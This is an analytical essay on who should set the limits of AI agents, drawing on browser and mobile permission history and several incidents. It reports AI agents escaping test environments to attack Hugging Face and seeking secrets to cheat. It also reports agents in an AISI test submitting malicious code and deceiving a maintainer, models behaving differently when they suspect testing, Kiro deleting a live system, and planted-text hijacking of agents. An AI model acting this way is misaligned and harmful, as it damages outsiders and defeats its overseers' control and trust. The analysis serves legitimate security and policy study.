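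In Anderson and Moore's best-known example, banks are in the vendor's position because they ran the cash machines and understood them much better than their customers did. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could usually leave the loss with the customer, yet they suffered more fraud, because staff who knew that complaints would fail became careless.

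Anderson and Moore also described how a software company in a young market leaves out protections that would get in the way of the users and developers it wants to attract, then adds them once it dominates. Claude Code, which has no sandbox on by default, fits this account. Codex competes for the same customers and has its sandbox on by default, so the pattern is at most a tendency.

A vendor has some reasons to care about outsiders that a single user lacks. It could lose customers if people trace a leak to its agent, and if it expected to lose more than 10 this way, it would keep the network closed. Courts and regulators can also find one company more easily than a million users. But both reasons depend on someone tracing the harm to the vendor and making it pay. If the vendor can prevent accidents most cheaply, that is a reason to make it bear their cost, but it doesn't mean the vendor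 already does.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reported on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company didn't know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that they were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

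During a hacking test run by OpenAI, roughly 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to an independent review by the research institute METR, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. The agents should have stayed inside the test environment, but OpenAI says they went looking for secret information that would help them cheat. OpenAI had built the models, set every limit on them and reduced their usual safeguards for the test. No customer was involved.

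OpenAI also had a chance to stop the Hugging Face breach earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents got into other companies' systems as well.

Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but hadn't tampered with the public models on its platform. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and work through a log of more than 17,000 events. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which made work for people who had nothing to do with OpenAI's test.

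A limit that only the vendor can lift may also harm outsiders. During the clean-up, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the request because it contained real attack material. Its staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face said this wasn't an argument against safety measures, and filters on what a model will answer are different from containment boundaries. But any harm that a vendor's fixed limits do to outsiders should be weighed against the harm they prevent.

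OpenAI disclosed its role, worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and tightened the controls on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, and he decided not to sue. According to TechSpot, he asked OpenAI to release details that researchers could study and to provide $100 million in computing power for work on security tools. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

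The incident happened during a laboratory hacking test, and OpenAI's customers don't get models with these safeguards reduced, so it is poor evidence about how OpenAI sets defaults. It is better evidence about whether a vendor's control is enough to protect outsiders, because the vendor had all the control and its boundary failed. Hugging Face didn't know whom to hold responsible for five days, and a decision-maker who expects to stay anonymous can ignore the 120 altogether.

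### The open side of a test environment

In the same month, the deployer set the limits in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a simulated hacking challenge with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access to let them download tools and to make the test resemble a real attacker's situation. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which it could do as a trusted testing partner.

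In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended, but the agents could still connect to systems outside AISI. An ordinary coding agent can have the same gap. Keeping an agent inside the project folder mainly protects the user's own files, whereas limiting its network access also protects other people. A user who considers only her own losses would therefore be more willing to give up the network limits.

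AISI's motives differed from those of the developer in the example, since its purpose is to find dangerous behaviour before the public is exposed to it. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. Giving the decision to a party that bears more of the loss would help prevent careless choices, but not necessarily honest misjudgments like this one.

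AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of discovering the problem. It then told GitHub, which hosts the software project, helped remove what the agent had left there, and contacted other affected people. Tests used to have internet access by default. Staff must now justify it, and AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

But the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test, had to deal with the malicious code before any of that. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Even a failed attack therefore takes time from outsiders, often people who maintain software without pay.

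Outsiders can't count on the agent to be considerate either. AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave when they didn't suspect a test.

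AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Both July incidents involved very capable models with reduced safeguards, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary user's agent harms a stranger.

### The outage at Amazon Web Services

A case closer to everyday use comes from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that in December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, which caused a 13-hour outage, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*.

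Amazon disputes this account. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says AI was not the cause. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud service is entirely false.

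Neither account is ideal, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. But the two are compatible on the engineer's permissions, which matter most for containment. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If Kiro was working with those permissions, it could delete whatever the engineer could, and a narrower role would probably have prevented the outage, whether the mistake was the agent's or the engineer's.

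Amazon adds that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That is a good reason to narrow the role for everyone who uses it. Agents may still make such accidents more frequent, though Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that they do.

Amazon was the agent's vendor and deployer and also owned the damaged system, so it could change whatever it wanted. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A vendor selling the same agent to another company couldn't have done this, because the deployer sets the permissions of a staff role. The incident is weak evidence of an externality, since the only outsiders affected were customers who temporarily couldn't look up their spending.

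### The owner of the visited system

Hugging Face never agreed to let OpenAI's agents in, and it shouldn't have needed to give a reason for keeping them out. This suggests that the owner of the system an agent visits is a third candidate for setting the limits. The owner bears much of the damage done there and can enforce a decision by, for example, closing an account or slowing requests that come too fast.

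Suppose the whole 120 in the earlier sum falls on a site's owner. The owner would refuse the agent, and that would be the right result. But the owner gets none of the user's 100, so an owner who looked only at its own losses would still refuse if its expected loss were only 20, even though letting the agent in would then be worth 50 overall. An online shop won't always be this strict, because it usually gains something from a visit that might lead to a sale, but it has no direct reason to count the time that an agent saves a customer.

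Some of an owner's losses aren't losses overall. If an agent finds a shopper the same kettle for $5 less elsewhere, the first shop loses a sale, but another shop gains one and the shopper keeps the $5. A crashed server or a hijacked account is different because the owner's loss isn't matched by a legitimate gain for someone else. An owner deciding for itself has no reason to separate the two kinds of loss, and may describe a competitor as a security risk.

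A system's owner clearly has the right to refuse an agent that enters without permission, but that right is much less clear when a user sends an agent to use an account the owner has already given her.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US court case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is about this issue. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The requests to Amazon always come from the user's own browser.

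Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's requests a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of covert intrusion and of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity replied publicly that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

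In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). She thought Amazon was likely to win whether or not its customers had agreed to the access (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued, but the appeals court paused her order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

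On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, threw out the order. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the hacking law applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. It considered the assistant a tool, however advanced. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon.

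That ended the hacking claim against Perplexity without settling whose permission counts, because if Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, it didn't need anyone's authorisation.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose people to criminal charges for using an AI browser. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon challenged the decision, but the court left it in place on 10 September.

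The ruling is narrower than it may seem. The same court had earlier held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site, and the judges distinguished that case from Perplexity's without overturning it. They also said they weren't deciding whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort law. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the outcome but warned that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

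The result also depends on where the browser runs. Ropes & Gray caution that a court might decide differently about an agent that contacts a site from its vendor's servers. ChatGPT's agent mode, which uses a remote browser, may well be such an agent. The court had to apply a law against hacking, under which it matters who accessed the computer. It would still be strange if an owner's right to refuse depended on where the browser runs, because the shopper wants the same thing and the shop has the same objections in both cases.

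### What Amazon did next

The appeals court had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that collected public data from the site, shows that such terms can be effective. The Ninth Circuit ruled that hiQ's data collection wasn't access without authorisation, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban.

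Amazon has now turned to contract law too. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling relied on what those servers did and didn't do, so the accusation could matter a good deal if Amazon can prove it.

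Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop for them saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had declined. If Meta had agreed, Muse's users would have had a fixed limit that Amazon, a third party, chose and Meta, the vendor, enforced.

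Amazon says agents should act openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. The comparison works for a company that resells someone else's service under its own name, but less well for a tool the customer uses herself, which is how the appeals court saw Comet. Few shops expect to decide whom a customer sends to collect her order.

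Amazon's complaints about Muse vary in strength. It says the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. If Muse does store those details, a break-in at Meta could harm both Amazon and its customers, although Meta says Muse can't see anyone's passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. That may be a worse experience for some shoppers, but they can judge it for themselves, and Amazon has a commercial interest in what they see.

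In its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed giving site owners this much power, citing competition and the open internet. A shop that decides which agents may use its site could admit its own and block everyone else's. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the brief and has its own interest in stopping websites from choosing their visitors' browsers.

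Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. He writes that server operators need to be able to block attacks but will claim more power than they need. If many sites used contracts to restrict agents, people would have to check whether they were allowed to visit each one or risk breaking the rules by accident.

The August ruling may have increased that risk for users. Perplexity escaped the hacking claim because the user was the one visiting Amazon, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against its own customers. A shopper who lets her agent buy a kettle has probably not read the Amazon conditions she would be breaking. She would have set the agent's limits herself and taken on a legal risk she didn't know about.

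Requiring agents to identify themselves would be a smaller demand. A site owner that could tell agents from people might let an agent fill a shopping basket but ask the customer to complete the payment, whereas now it has to ignore agents or try to catch them. Perplexity's reluctance to identify its assistant is understandable, though, because Amazon had already said it would refuse the assistant, and a vendor has little reason to identify its agent if the only result is a block.

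Even an owner with an undisputed right to refuse access can protect only its own system. If planted text makes the agent on the developer's laptop send her customers' records to an attacker's site, the owner of that site has no reason to refuse them.

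## What browser sandboxing shows

Web browsers were running strangers' code on people's computers long before agents existed. Browser makers once left many dangerous decisions to users, but now they isolate web pages without asking, and most users never notice. This history supports having vendors set the isolation for agents, though an agent needs far more access than a web page does.

### From approval to isolation

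In 1996 Microsoft introduced ActiveX, which let a web page offer Internet Explorer a small program called a control, for example to play a video. The browser typically showed the name of the publisher that had signed the control and asked the user whether to install it. The signature did not limit what the control could do. If the user agreed, the control ran with all the user's permissions and could read or delete any file the user could.

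A page could also do damage without asking the user for permission. Most browsers of the time ran as a single program, usually with all of the user's permissions. An attacker who found a bug in the part that displayed images could take over the whole browser and then access the user's files.

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes a different design, used in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google built Chrome. The rendering engine, which reads a page's code and turns it into a picture, runs in a sandbox with almost no access to the computer. A separate trusted part, the browser kernel, handles files, passwords and the network. An attacker who takes over the rendering engine still has to go through the kernel, which blocks access to the user's files.

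To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues reviewed the 129 security flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the previous year. Of these, 54 let an attacker run any code, and Chromium's sandbox would have contained 38 of them (70%). Another 11 would have been in the kernel, where more sandboxing wouldn't have helped with most of them. Four of the remaining five were in Internet Explorer's handling of ActiveX. All three researchers worked for Google at the time, and they acknowledge that counting flaws is an imperfect measure.

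Chromium's developers found a flaw in the browser after they had built its sandbox. A malicious page could make the browser request files that the page shouldn't be able to read. The browser's kernel blocked requests for files on the user's computer, although nobody had designed it with this flaw in mind. But it did fetch material from other websites, because legitimate pages routinely request such material.

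The design had to work with existing websites, since people wouldn't use a browser that broke them. Chromium passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and its developers visited the 500 most popular sites and fixed the problems they found. A stricter product from VMware ran Firefox in a virtual machine that couldn't read any of the user's files, even a photo she wanted to upload.

Chromium solved the upload problem without an extra prompt. When the user selects a file in the usual file picker, the browser kernel treats her choice as permission to upload that file and no other. She has to choose the file anyway, so the security check adds no work for her.

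Google left one large gap in the sandbox. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside it with the user's full privileges, because many websites depended on them. Users could turn on an experimental option to sandbox plug-ins, but this might have made the plug-ins unstable. Even in a browser designed around isolation, the vendor left isolation off by default where it would have caused the most disruption.

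### Isolating websites from each other

The 2008 design protected the user's files but not her online accounts. Pages from different websites could share a rendering engine, so an attacker who took it over could steal another site's login cookies. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of attacks that exploit how processors work and can read a program's memory even if the browser has no bugs.

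Google responded with site isolation, which gives each website its own restricted process and keeps most sensitive data from other sites out of that process. Google turned it on for desktop users in 2018. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) compared equal groups of Chrome users with and without it. Chrome used 9–13% more memory with site isolation, or about 75 megabytes more for the median user. The time before a page showed its first content rose by at most 2.25%. Returning to a previous page slowed more, from 177 to 227 milliseconds for some of the fastest loads.

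In the six months after site isolation launched, Google received two reports of bugs that let one site read another's data, compared with nine in the six months before. Site isolation limited the damage from both of the later bugs. The numbers are small, but protection against Spectre alone probably justified the extra memory it used.

Users could not have done this themselves. It took almost 450,000 lines of code, and the engineers had to avoid breaking sites that mislabel their files. A simple filter would have blocked 20% of the responses it checked. The filter they built looks at a file's contents before blocking it, and blocks less than 1%.

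Site isolation also let Google relax other restrictions. Browser makers had first responded to Spectre by giving web pages less precise clocks and disabling a feature that programs such as AutoCAD relied on. Once each site had its own process, Chrome could restore the feature and the clocks' precision. Claude Code's sandbox similarly removes the need for most approval prompts.

Google set the limit on both desktops and phones, but chose a weaker one for phones. According to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019), Chrome for Android began by isolating only sites where users enter passwords, presumably because phones have less memory to spare.

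### What people do with a warning they can ignore

Browsers still ask the user when they can't be sure something is dangerous. A certificate warning, for example, appears when the browser can't confirm it has a secure connection to the right website. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, but more often the site's owner has made a mistake. The user can usually continue anyway, so these warnings provide large-scale evidence from ordinary browsing of how people use an override.

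*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) records how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million real warnings. The table gives the share they clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

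People took most of these warnings seriously. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. One likely reason is that nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct, while most of an agent's approval prompts are about harmless actions. The warnings also fill the page and state the danger, unlike typical approval prompts.

Certificate warnings are more like approval prompts because so many are false alarms. Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell which warnings were caused by real attacks, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that 70% of decisions were wrong. But 47% of the users who continued in Chrome did so within 1.5 seconds, so they can't have thought about the warning for long. Users also clicked through the most common certificate error faster and more often than the rarer ones, which is consistent with the approval fatigue people develop with agents.

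Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates comes from their design. Firefox remembered an exception permanently by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If someone turned back from one faulty site but visited another nine times, Firefox would record a click-through rate of 50% and Chrome 90%. Chrome also blocked more of the most sensitive sites outright, so its figures exclude them.

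Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical on average, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for those on Windows. Linux users have less reason to worry about malicious software, but they can still type a password into a fake site.

### How redesign changed the decision

Google then tried to write a better certificate warning, described in *Improving SSL Warnings* by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues. The team wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to turn back. It replaced the technical language with short, plain sentences, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

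In a 2014 field experiment, Google's redesign of a browser warning raised the share of warnings that users heeded from 31% to 58%. The new text in the old layout raised it by only about one percentage point. After Google released the redesign to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

Understanding barely improved with the new text. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might have the email read by a hacker or might get malicious software on the computer. Only 49% of people who saw the new text chose the right answer, about the same as guessing, compared with 38% of those who saw the old Chrome text.

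Google had therefore changed millions of decisions without making them better informed. That is probably a good result when users lose little by making the safe choice. But some people may have missed the small link and thought they couldn't continue, or switched to another browser. Felt and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, though they saw no complaints from users who couldn't find the link.

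So even when users can override a limit, their choice depends heavily on which button the vendor highlights. An agent's vendor may have a commercial reason to highlight "always allow".

How long an override lasts matters too. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, tested six policies on about 1.6 million Chrome warnings. One dropped the user's exception when the browser restarted, and the other five kept it for a fixed period, from one day to three months. Users heeded between 56% and 70% of warnings, depending on the policy. Part of that difference arises because a browser that keeps an exception shows fewer repeat warnings for people to dismiss.

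Weinberger and Felt wanted to avoid repeated false alarms without making one mistake permanent. Chrome adopted their proposal to keep an exception to a certificate warning for a fixed period, and to delete it early if the site later presents a valid certificate. Agents could treat "always allow" the same way. A developer who lets her agent use the network to download a library probably doesn't mean to leave that access open for a year.

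### HSTS lets the website remove the override

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) lets a website tell browsers to connect to it only over a valid secure connection. If the site's certificate fails, the browser blocks the page and normally gives the user no way to continue. Chrome also has a built-in list of sites whose owners want this treatment, so it can protect people on their first visit. In Akhawe and Felt's study, users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Chrome's figure included warnings from certificate pinning, a related protection.

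With HSTS, a website's operator chooses the stricter rule and the browser enforces it. The user can no longer override certificate warnings on that site but still can elsewhere. The operator is well placed to choose because it knows how sensitive the site's data is and whether it can keep its certificates valid. It also suffers much of the harm from a mistake, since an expired certificate locks out the site's visitors.

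A browser maker could instead remove the override everywhere. Weinberger and Felt found that UC Mini, a browser for Android, did this. Removing it protects people on banking sites, but it also keeps them out of a harmless hobby site whose owner forgot to renew a certificate.

An equivalent of HSTS for agents might let a cloud company declare that no agent may delete a customer's database without a separate confirmation. Agent vendors would enforce the rule, and a developer in a hurry couldn't switch it off. The rule would be harder to enforce than HSTS, because a browser can check a certificate mechanically, while an agent can delete data in many ways. The cloud company would also have to trust vendors to enforce the rule, or enforce it on its own servers.

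HSTS also requires little of browsers. Any browser can make a secure connection, so a site can't easily use the standard to shut out a competitor's browser. Amazon, by contrast, wanted to refuse Perplexity's shopping assistant altogether. A standard for agents would be easier to defend if it covered how an agent behaves, regardless of whose agent it is.

Some browser makers already want websites to have more say. *AI agents and the web* (Brosset, 2025) describes WebMCP, a proposal from teams at Microsoft Edge and Google that would let a page offer agents defined functions, so they don't have to work out which buttons to press. WebMCP would give websites less power than HSTS does, because it offers agents a safe way to use a page without blocking the other ways.

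### Where the comparison breaks down

A web page comes from a stranger and needs almost none of the user's authority. It has to appear on the screen and exchange data with its own site, but it rarely needs access to the user's files. Browser makers could remove that access for everyone because users lose very little by it.

An agent is useful because it has some of the user's authority. Sood (2026), in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome, because giving your accounts to AI*, reports that if a user permits it, Google's agent Gemini Spark can use her logged-in accounts and saved credentials to contact landlords about apartments she has bookmarked. It couldn't send the messages without that access.

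The two kinds of sandbox also face different attacks. Chromium's sandbox is meant to contain a page that breaks into the browser. An attacker who hijacks an agent with planted text may not need to break into anything, because the agent already has permission to read the user's email and send replies.

Chromium's way of granting access to files doesn't carry over easily to agents either. It suits someone uploading a photo, because she knows which one she wants, but a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug may not know which 40 files it will need. Claude Cowork's shared folder is the closest equivalent, but it covers much more than one file. Chromium's permission also ended when the page's process closed, whereas old Cowork sessions kept their access.

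The comparison still holds for the parts of an agent's work that need little authority. Running tests or compiling a downloaded library doesn't require the developer's cloud keys, so a vendor can block access to them by default with little inconvenience to her. Codex's default sandbox offers part of this protection, since commands can read the keys but have no network access to send them out. Internet Explorer 7's protected mode on Windows Vista was weaker, because it restricted writing but let an attacker read the user's files and send them out.

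The history of browser sandboxing also supports fixed limits less than it may seem to. A developer can turn off Chrome's sandbox by starting the browser with "--no-sandbox", but hardly anyone else has a reason to, because the sandbox so rarely gets in the way. The sandboxes in Zhong and colleagues' reports blocked tests and builds, so people had a daily reason to turn them off.

### How Google limits the agent in Chrome

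Google now has to solve both problems in the same product, because Chrome includes an agent that can browse for the user. Google first offered the feature with its most expensive subscriptions. In December 2026, it extended the feature to a cheaper plan in the United States and India, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

Site isolation keeps one website from reading another's data, but an agent often has to carry information between them. Parker (2025) warns in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a hijacked agent with access to every site would in effect undo site isolation. If a user were logged in to her email and her bank, an attacker could steal data from both.

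Google's design limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. If a user asks it to buy the ingredients for a recipe, Chrome might let it read the recipe site, and read, click and type on the grocery site. Chrome would not show the agent content from unrelated sites, including advertisements embedded in a page. A separate checking component decides which sites to add. It never sees the web pages themselves, so text planted in a page can't reach it directly. The first version kept only one list, of sites where the agent could both read and act.

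Another model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic, too, sees only a description of the action. Chrome also requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message, which is a weaker promise because it depends partly on a model recognising when to pause.

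Under this arrangement, the user chooses the task and approves some of the riskiest steps, while Google's software decides which websites the task requires. The browser enforces that list, but the protection it gives depends on how well the software chose the sites. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. Both her email and her bank are relevant, so the agent could carry a false account number from a planted email to the bank's site. Her main protection would then be the confirmation before the payment, which would work only if she noticed the wrong number.

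In November 2026, Google engineers proposed permissions that a browser could enforce on AI agents. According to IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), a Chinese news report, they want to extend WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that lets other software control a browser. The user or the browser would decide which sites an agent could visit and whether it could click or type there. For example, an agent might be allowed to look through a shop's products but not to open an outside payment site. The user could interrupt the agent or withdraw its permissions, and the browser could mark the tabs the agent controlled.

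The proposal is still a prototype, and Google hopes other browsers will adopt it as part of the standard. That would let a browser restrict agents from many vendors, which is useful if some vendors are careless. It would also give Google, which makes its own agent, some influence over its competitors' agents.

The proposed permissions can't distinguish between buttons, so an agent allowed to click on a site could still press "delete". The browser can enforce a rule about clicking, but it can't block that particular click unless the website identifies which button deletes the customer's records.

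## What mobile app permissions show

Smartphones divide the decision between the vendor and the user more clearly than browsers do. Google's Android and Apple's iOS run every app in its own sandbox, which keeps it out of other apps' private data, and neither system has an ordinary setting that turns the sandbox off. The user controls a second layer, permissions. An app must request access to anything outside its sandbox, such as the phone's location, contacts or camera, and the user can refuse.

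*The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, which first appeared in 2019, describes Android's approach as multi-party consent, meaning the system should block an action unless everyone involved agrees to it. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) lists three parties: the user, the app's developer, and the platform or service provider.

Mobile users can grant or refuse only the permissions that the platform lets apps request. For example, a user can't give a game access to a banking app's private files. Laptops don't restrict programs this way by default, so a coding agent can normally open its user's cloud credentials.

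### From a list at installation to a question during use

Early versions of Android showed the user a list of permissions before installing an app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions. Google didn't review apps before they went on sale, so the list was supposed to warn people about bad apps.

*Android Permissions*, a 2012 study by Felt, Ha and colleagues, found that the list of permissions shown when installing an app didn't protect most people. In an online survey, 17.5% of 308 Android users said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People may exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 24 users install a coupon app, without mentioning permissions. Four (17%) looked at the list. Ten knew about it but didn't look, including three who said they had stopped reading it. The other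 ten didn't know it existed.

Few people understood the permissions either. Each survey respondent got three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and 8 of 302 (3%) answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers included at least one correct choice.

Some of the confusion came from Google's wording. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it let an app make calls. The researchers had trouble too. After writing their question about the camera permission, they discovered that any app could view or edit the user's photos without needing a permission, which changed the correct answer.

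About a fifth of the people in the laboratory study noticed permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing about suspicious permissions in app reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read. Reviews would probably work less well for agents, because a flashlight app that requests access to text messages does so on everybody's phone, while what an agent does depends on each user's task, files and accounts.

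Android 6, released in 2015, began asking for the more sensitive permissions while people used an app. Users could now refuse one request and keep the app. They could also see what prompted a request, such as when a map app requested their location just after they tapped "directions". Apple's iOS already asked for permission the first time an app tried to use someone's location, contacts or photos.

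Google still lets apps have minor permissions, such as internet access, without prompting the user. The vendor therefore sets many limits by deciding what it will never ask the user about.

### How often apps used their access

A permission prompt shows that an app is requesting access, but not how often the app will use it. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how often apps used their access, just before Android changed its prompts. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week, and the phones recorded every request for a permission-protected resource.

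The phones recorded 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases, the user had no sign that the app was running, often because the screen was off. Many of these requests were trivial, such as checking for an internet connection. But about 5,100 times a day per person, or once every 17 seconds, an app obtained sensitive data, mostly the user's location, or sent a text message. Android displayed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps usually determined the location in other ways, so the icon appeared for 0.04% of location requests.

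No one could answer a prompt every 17 seconds. But if a company asks only once, as Apple did, someone may sensibly let an app use her location while she is looking at a map and not realise that the app will keep using it when the phone is in her pocket.

At the end of the week, the researchers asked participants about a sample of the requests, including what they would have blocked.

| What the user could see | Requests discussed | Share users would have blocked |
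|---|---|---|
| The app was open or visibly running | 243 | 29% |
| The phone was in use, but the app was not visible | 180 | 43% |
| The screen was off | 250 | 50% |

While the phone was in use, participants would have blocked 35% of requests overall, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. The usual reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. One participant didn't know why an alarm clock needed their location.

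The participants' answers had no consequences for them, and the participants may have been wrong about what an app needed. Wijesekera and colleagues mention that AppFence, an earlier system that let users withhold data from apps or give them false data, broke features in a third of the apps tested. The sample was also small. Still, the study is good evidence that people had accepted access they didn't want, because the only alternative was to give up the app.

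The study by Wijesekera and colleagues also supports the claim that the right limit varies from person to person. The same request bothered some participants and not others, and two standard questionnaires about privacy attitudes didn't predict who would object. The researchers concluded that a phone would have to learn each user's preferences from that user's decisions.

A follow-up, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), proposed software that detects when the circumstances of a request have changed. If a user had allowed an app to use her location while it was open, the phone wouldn't prompt her again for that, but it would if the app requested her location in the background. This makes better use of the user's attention, as long as the software can tell which changes she would care about.

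### What Google and Apple corrected

Apple and Google later let users grant some permissions temporarily. In 2019, Apple let users share their location with an app just once. In 2020, Android 11 added one-time permission for the location, camera and microphone. For these permissions, users no longer have to choose between refusing a useful request and granting it indefinitely.

Android 11 also began removing sensitive permissions from apps that people hadn't opened for a few months. The user doesn't have to remember what she agreed to or find the right setting. If she returns to a hiking app in the summer, the app will request her location again. Automatic removal suits cases like this, where the user can undo a mistake with one tap and forgotten access could do real harm. Old Claude Cowork sessions, by contrast, kept their access.

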